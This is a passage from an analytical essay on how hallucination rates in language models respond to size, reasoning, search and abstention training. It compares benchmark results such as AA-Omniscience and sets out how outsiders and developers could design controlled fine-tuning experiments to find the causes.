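The last step in size, from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, lowered the average hallucination rate by 4.1 percentage points. Other changes lowered it more. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5's rate by 7.0 points. The rate for the next release, GPT-5.2, was 13.0 points lower than for GPT-5 without reasoning, and web search lowered the rate of GPT-5.2 with reasoning by 15.6 points, from 53.8% to 38.2%. Feedback training could have contributed to the gap between releases, but so could new pretraining data, and the test cannot separate their effects.

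More reasoning does not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rates at the three effort levels differed by less than two percentage points, and DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated about as often as its ordinary one (76.8% and 75.8%).

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess on the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen a little about them in training. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. A developer's abstention training could therefore look effective on invented items and still leave most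 errors about obscure facts uncorrected.

### Search finds sources without making claims match them

Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but its programming answers got slightly worse. On research questions, Fan and colleagues measured separately how often the cited source was wrong and how often it failed to support the claim.

| Research questions | Wrong source: without / with search | Unsupported claim: without / with search |
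|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% / 6.4% | 73.8% / 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% / 7.0% | 83.9% / 29.5% |

Both systems almost stopped citing wrong sources, but GPT-5.2 still attached unsupported claims to real ones about half the time. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which the models often couldn't open because they were PDFs. The difference between the two may therefore reflect their search habits more than their tendency to invent things.

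A test of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, found a similar split. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the company Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions for the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and is unlike ordinary searches, and Oumi used its own model as the judge. If the result holds, the newer system hallucinated less as measured by factual accuracy but more as measured by support from the linked pages.

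### AA-Omniscience: similar knowledge, different rates

AA-Omniscience tests recall without search, and its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. In the first results, from November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. General ability did not predict the rate either. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did better on the benchmark's overall index than newer models that beat it on most other tests.

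Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, has since replaced it with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy and so lowers most models' scores. The new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 (correct minus false answers, per 100 questions), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

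The published figures are enough to calculate the share of false answers, with a rounding error of about a point.

| Model | Correct | False | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First version* | | | | |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| *Version 1.1* | | | | |
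| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the current test, but it gives false answers to more than two thirds of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but makes about a quarter as many false statements. Carbon has the higher net score when the penalty subtracted for each false answer is more than about half a point. With 3,000 questions, the net scores have a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points, so Carbon's lead over Fable is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-point gap between the Claude models could be.

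Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the old version of the test in September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues' formula gives a rate of 0% to any model that never answers, so a tiny model that nearly always abstains will have a lower rate than every large one.

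Three comparisons between successive or competing models suggest that developers can change this rate without changing much else. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder reports that the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's. If that means Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model gave about 17 fewer false answers per 100 questions and almost the same number of correct ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' April results, 17%, although it was well behind the leading models on general ability. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

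Abstention training reduced false answers in several of the open models while leaving accuracy unchanged. But a new system instruction, better calibration from pretraining or a hidden second check of each answer could produce the same figures. Google, xAI and OpenAI would each have to say what they changed to establish the cause. Developers also have a growing reason to lower the hallucination rate, since Artificial Analysis now gives it a 5% weight in its overall index, with another 10% for accuracy on the same questions.

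Outsiders also test a service rather than a single model, so the answers may come from more than one model. The Claude entries carry labels such as "Default Fallback", and an older entry lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Claude Fable 5. This suggests that a second model answers when the first declines a request.

*HalluWorld* (2026) removes differences in knowledge by asking about artificial worlds whose contents the testers define, so no model could have learned the answers. On its twelve hardest settings, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 17.1%. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 were practically equal, at 17.8% and 17.9%. On HalluHard, the previous Opus led Sonnet by more than five points. Some of the larger model's advantage on HalluHard may therefore have come from knowledge, but the two tests differ in many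 other ways, and the choice of hard settings in *HalluWorld* depended on where models had failed.

HalluHard and AA-Omniscience use only text, so they don't show whether the improvements of 2026 extend to these models' descriptions of photographs.

### What each level of access permits

To find the cause of a difference, outsiders have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. How much they can change depends on their access.

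| Access | What an outsider can vary | What stays hidden or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | prompts, search, reasoning effort | all training |
| Hosted supervised fine-tuning | example answers, including "I don't know" | earlier training, the training code |
| Hosted preference fine-tuning | preference pairs | the same, and the form of the loss |
| Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning | prompts and the rule that scores answers | the same, and the update method |
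| Downloadable weights | data, loss, which layers to train | earlier training |
| Weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints | also the stage at which feedback begins | little |

Testers who can see only a model's answers can still run two versions of it twice, once allowing them to abstain and once requiring them to answer every question. If the versions are equally accurate when they have to answer, the newer one has probably learned when to abstain rather than learned more facts. The *Nature* article reports this test on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. The same test on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would show how much of the fall from 92% to 51% came from abstention.

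Such comparisons are possible only while both versions are available. OpenAI kept GPT-5.3 Instant for paying ChatGPT users for three months after its successor appeared, so users could check the 52.5% claim in ChatGPT only until August. Outsiders may also lack access to new models. Tom's Hardware reports that Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to people who defend computer systems against attack, with wider access to follow.

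Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a proprietary model without seeing its weights. In 2025 OpenAI offered supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning, each for certain models. Customers could train GPT-4o on example answers to questions about images. Preference training was available for the GPT-4.1 models but took only text, and reinforcement fine-tuning was available for o4-mini at $100 per hour of training. Google offered supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 models with text, images, audio and video. The only Anthropic model customers could fine-tune was the small Claude 3 Haiku, using text, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Most of these models were smaller or older than the companies' best, so a result on them would still leave the largest models untested.

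OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens for supervised training of GPT-4.1, so one pass over the 36 million answer tokens in a set like F-DPO's would cost $900, a moderate price for a single experiment. By comparison, training an open 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips would cost about $40 to $60.

Because the loss is fixed, customers cannot use several methods that worked on open models, including F-DPO's margin, RLHF-V's extra weight on corrected words and mDPO's comparison of images. Reinforcement fine-tuning is more flexible because the customer writes the scoring rule. A score of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a false answer sets the same 50% confidence threshold as the three-valued reward in TruthRL. Someone with access to this service could test whether this scoring rule works on a proprietary reasoning model, and vary the score for abstaining to find the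 value at which the model stops answering.

Hosted training of open-weight models removes some of these limits. Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, provides the hardware while customers write their own loss and training loop. It trains LoRA adapters, which customers can download. Small research groups can use it to train models that don't fit on their own computers.

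Contract terms limit where the feedback may come from. In 2025 the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models. Such outputs include truth labels from GPT-4o-mini and corrected answers written by a Claude model. It is less clear whether an academic experiment that publicly releases a fine-tuned model counts as competition, and the answer could differ between companies. Researchers can avoid the question by using an open-weight judge whose licence permits such use, as Chen and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B.

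### The problem of earlier training

Every finished assistant has already gone through some feedback training, and outsiders seldom know what it was, so a small gain from further fine-tuning is hard to interpret. Suppose a pretrained model gives 40 false answers in 100, and its maker's feedback training removes the 20 that are easiest to correct. If an outsider then applies a method that would have removed the same 20 from the pretrained model, they will measure no gain even though the method works.

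If a developer's earlier training rewarded guessing, a little abstention training may produce a large drop in hallucination, mostly by undoing the effects of that earlier training. The starting point also mattered in open models, where factuality tuning helped Llama-2-Chat far less than it helped the same base model without Meta's chat training.

Larger proprietary models have probably had more feedback training than small open ones, from more annotators and better judges. If outside feedback helps them less, the reason could therefore be this earlier training rather than their size. Downloadable weights do not solve this problem unless the maker also releases a version from before the feedback training.

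### Tests that open models now allow

Open-weight models are now large enough to test the main claims far beyond 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, an estimated 50 billion of them active for each token, and takes text, images and video. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by 27 July 2026.

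Based on the compute formulas, training such a model with one pass of DPO over 45,000 text pairs would take only about ten H100-hours at ordinary efficiency. Memory is the obstacle, because even 4-bit LoRA training would need about 1.6 terabytes, or at least 21 H100s.

With that equipment, researchers could test for cross-modal transfer in a very large model. They would train one copy on text pairs labelled for truth, then compare it with a copy given no further training and, as a control, a third trained on the same number of ordinary text preferences. A fourth copy, trained on corrected image descriptions, would show how much of the possible gain the text feedback had achieved.

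This experiment doesn't require knowing the model's earlier training, because all the copies share it. It would show what additional feedback does to this assistant, but not what feedback would have done to the pretrained model or whether size was responsible for the result. Kimi K3's reasoning was also always on at launch, so testers using Moonshot's service then couldn't compare answers with and without it.

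To measure the effect of size, researchers need several models with the same training history. Olmo 3 comes closest, because the Allen Institute for AI has published its training data and checkpoints from successive stages at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers can start both sizes from a checkpoint saved before preference training and give each the same amount of new feedback on the model's own answers. They can also repeat the run without truth labels. But Olmo 3 takes only text, and its larger version is about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's size.

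### What a developer could disclose

Only developers can run the same comparison on proprietary models. They would need to test the checkpoints immediately before and after the feedback stage, for at least two model sizes from the same generation, with the same instructions and search turned off. A control run with the same amount of ordinary preference training would show whether the truth labels mattered. A third run with search turned on would show how much of the product's improvement came from search.

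For each checkpoint, the useful figures are the numbers of correct answers, false answers and abstentions, plus the number of claims in long answers. Repeating the test on images and counting the same three kinds of answer would cover visual hallucination. Developers would also have to say whether the feedback came from people, documents or another model, and have someone check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand.

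None of this requires publishing the weights or the exact number of parameters. A developer could report that one model is ten times as large as another, or let an outside evaluator run the tests under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's 2023 comparison for GPT-4 had part of this design. It included a test of misconceptions, but it covered only one model size and did not control for the kind of feedback.
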